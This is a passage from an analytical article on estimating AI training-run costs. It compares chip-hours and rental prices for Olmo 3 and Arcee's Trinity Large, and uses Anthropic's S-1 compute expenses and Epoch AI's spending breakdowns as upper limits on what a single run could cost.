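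The opposite mistake, assuming that the job had all 1,024 chips from the first day, gives 1.09 million chip-hours, which is 12% too many for the pretraining job. Ai2's $2.75 million figure includes the full cluster throughout. That is fair as a cost of the project because Ai2 had dedicated all those chips to Olmo 3. Some of them may have been doing other Olmo 3 work at the time.

The $2.75 million total also excludes training done after the first version of the model. Ai2 continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. At $2 per chip-hour, that adds $226,000, or 8%, so an estimate for the later model is not directly comparable with the $2.75 million.

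### Trinity Large: real spending on more than one run

Arcee AI, an American start-up, released Trinity Large in January 2026. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* quotes Arcee's announcement, which puts "this entire effort" at $20 million over six months, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. This is money the company actually spent, but the total covers four models, not just Trinity Large.

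The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 B300 GPUs and two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, on 512 H200s. The Decoder, citing the company, reports that the large run took 33 days. In the Interconnects interview, Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, recalled that Nano took a little over 30 days and Mini about 45.

| Model | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
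|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 1.62 million |
| Trinity Mini | 512 H200s | about 45 | 0.55 million |
| Trinity Nano | 512 H200s | just over 30 | 0.37 million |

These numbers are worth checking in the technical report, because the published transcript of the interview was generated by a speech-recognition program. In the transcript, Atkins gives the size of the large cluster as "twenty-two thousand forty-eight" B300s, and an estimate based on that figure would be nearly eleven times too high. Atkins also calls the smaller cluster's GPUs H100s at one point and H200s at another.

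The $20 million can rule out some estimates for the large run, but it can't confirm one. At the November 2026 rental price of $10.85 per B300-hour, the large run would have cost $17.6 million. The H200s, at $2 an hour, would have added about $1.8 million, leaving $0.6 million for the data, the storage, the fourth model and six months of salaries at a company of about 30 people. That is too little to be believable, so Arcee must have paid less per B300-hour, as expected for a run that ended before rents reached their late-2026 level.

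Subtracting a rough estimate of staff costs lowers the upper limit further. Cottier and colleagues assume a median of $330,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including equity. Thirty people at that rate cost about $5 million in six months, which leaves about $13 million for the large run, or $8 per chip-hour, before paying for any data. At the $3.15 an hour calculated earlier for an owner's recent chips at Colossus 2, the run would cost $5 million. Arcee's spending is consistent with any cost between $5 million and $13 million, and probably with some outside that range, since the salary figure is a guess.

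VentureBeat nevertheless reported that Arcee had committed the $20 million to "a single 33-day training run". That would be $12.33 per chip-hour, more than the rental price of a B300 even in November 2026. VentureBeat treated the cost of a six-month programme as the cost of one run, the reverse of the DeepSeek mistake. The Decoder attributed the same $20 million to a later version, Trinity-Large-Thinking. But when Arcee published the figure, Atkins was still planning another month of reinforcement learning, so the $20 million probably doesn't cover all of that version's training.

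Trinity Large is a harsher test of the FLOP-based method. The model has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Arcee decided against 8-bit training because it was already trying too many new things at once. If a B300's 16-bit peak is about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, the figure Microsoft AI gives for the closely related GB200, then 1.62 million chip-hours imply a utilization of only 9%. A FLOP-based estimate at the usual 40% utilization would give 368,000 chip-hours, less than a quarter of the actual number, and an estimate at the 20% that Microsoft AI achieved would still give less than half of it.

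Arcee's engineers had reasons to expect a slow run because the B300 systems were brand new, early versions of the training software didn't fully support them, and later versions ran more slowly on them. An outsider would have had no good way to estimate how much these problems slowed the run, but multiplying 2,048 chips by 33 days automatically includes any slowdown.

The 33-day default happens to be exactly right for Trinity Large. For Olmo 3 it would have been 41% too short.

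| Model | Dollars per chip-hour | Origin of the dollar figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $2.00 | recorded hours × an assumed rental price |
| Olmo 3 | $2.00 | recorded hours × an assumed rental price |
| OPT-175B | – | recorded hours × a rough hourly rate for the cluster |
| BLOOM-176B | $1.03 | a share of the project's grant |
| Trinity Large | at most $12.33 | the company's spending on four models |

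None of the five is an invoice for one run.

### Company accounts as a ceiling

Audited accounts are more reliable than a number in a blog post, and a company's total spending on computing is an upper limit on what it spent on any one run. Anthropic filed its S-1, the document required before a sale of shares, on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025.

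Excluding spending that didn't go to research lowers the upper limit on a run's cost. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers, which leaves roughly $6 billion. The limit is lower still for a run that started and finished between January and March. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the second-quarter expense was $5.6 billion, so a first-quarter run can't have cost more than the remaining $3.3 billion or so.

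These limits are still very loose. The $6 billion limit would rule out an estimate of $10 billion for a Claude model trained in the first half of 2026, but it allows both $500 million and $5 billion, which differ by a factor of ten. Final runs took 10–23% of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If Anthropic's share was similar, all its final runs in those six months would have cost $0.6–1.4 billion together. But that range is itself an estimate based on other companies, and the filing doesn't confirm it.

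The bill also cannot be converted back into a number of chips, because Anthropic, Forlini writes, spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. At October's H100 price of $2.74 an hour, $8.9 billion would pay for about 750,000 H100s running throughout the six months. At November's B200 price, it would pay for 216,000 B200s. Neither figure realistically describes Anthropic's hardware or shows how many chips were used for any one model.

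Dates also complicate the comparison, because the cost of a run that began in November 2025 and continued into 2026 is split between two years' accounts. Compute spending is growing so quickly that the choice of quarter can matter more than the choice of price. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of that year and about 23 times the total for 2023.

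Some of the larger numbers in the filing don't put a ceiling on training costs. The $542–567 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing is for future years. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year is a $72.4 billion accounting charge, unrelated to training, for changes in the value of financial instruments such as convertible notes.

Epoch AI has divided spending at three companies into categories. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-sale documents, and those for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year.

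| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and other | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

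The later S-1 allows a partial check of the Anthropic column. Epoch AI's two computing rows add up to $6.8 billion for 2025. Subtracting the $2.3 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half leaves $4.5 billion for the second, or about $2.2 billion a quarter. That is between the average of $1.2 billion a quarter in early 2025 and the $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The press reports were therefore probably about right, although Epoch AI's categories may not match the filing's exactly.

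The R&D row is the useful one for testing a single model, but it rules out few estimates. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing in those nine months. The $0.53 million for M1's reinforcement learning is under half a percent of that, and even the highest estimate for Hailuo 02, $51 million, is well below it. Likewise, the top of the range for GPT-4.5, $750 million, is only 15% of OpenAI's estimated R&D computing spending in 2024, so that total can't narrow the range.

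A ceiling on a run's cost is most useful when the company does little besides train one model. Arcee's $20 million is less than four times the lowest plausible cost of its largest run, whereas Anthropic's $6 billion would probably cover several large runs and many experiments.

More detailed reporting could narrow the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate their computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. A breakdown by purpose would replace guesses about how much computing went to research. To test an estimate for a particular model, the evaluators would also need the chip-hours used to train it and the price Anthropic paid for them.
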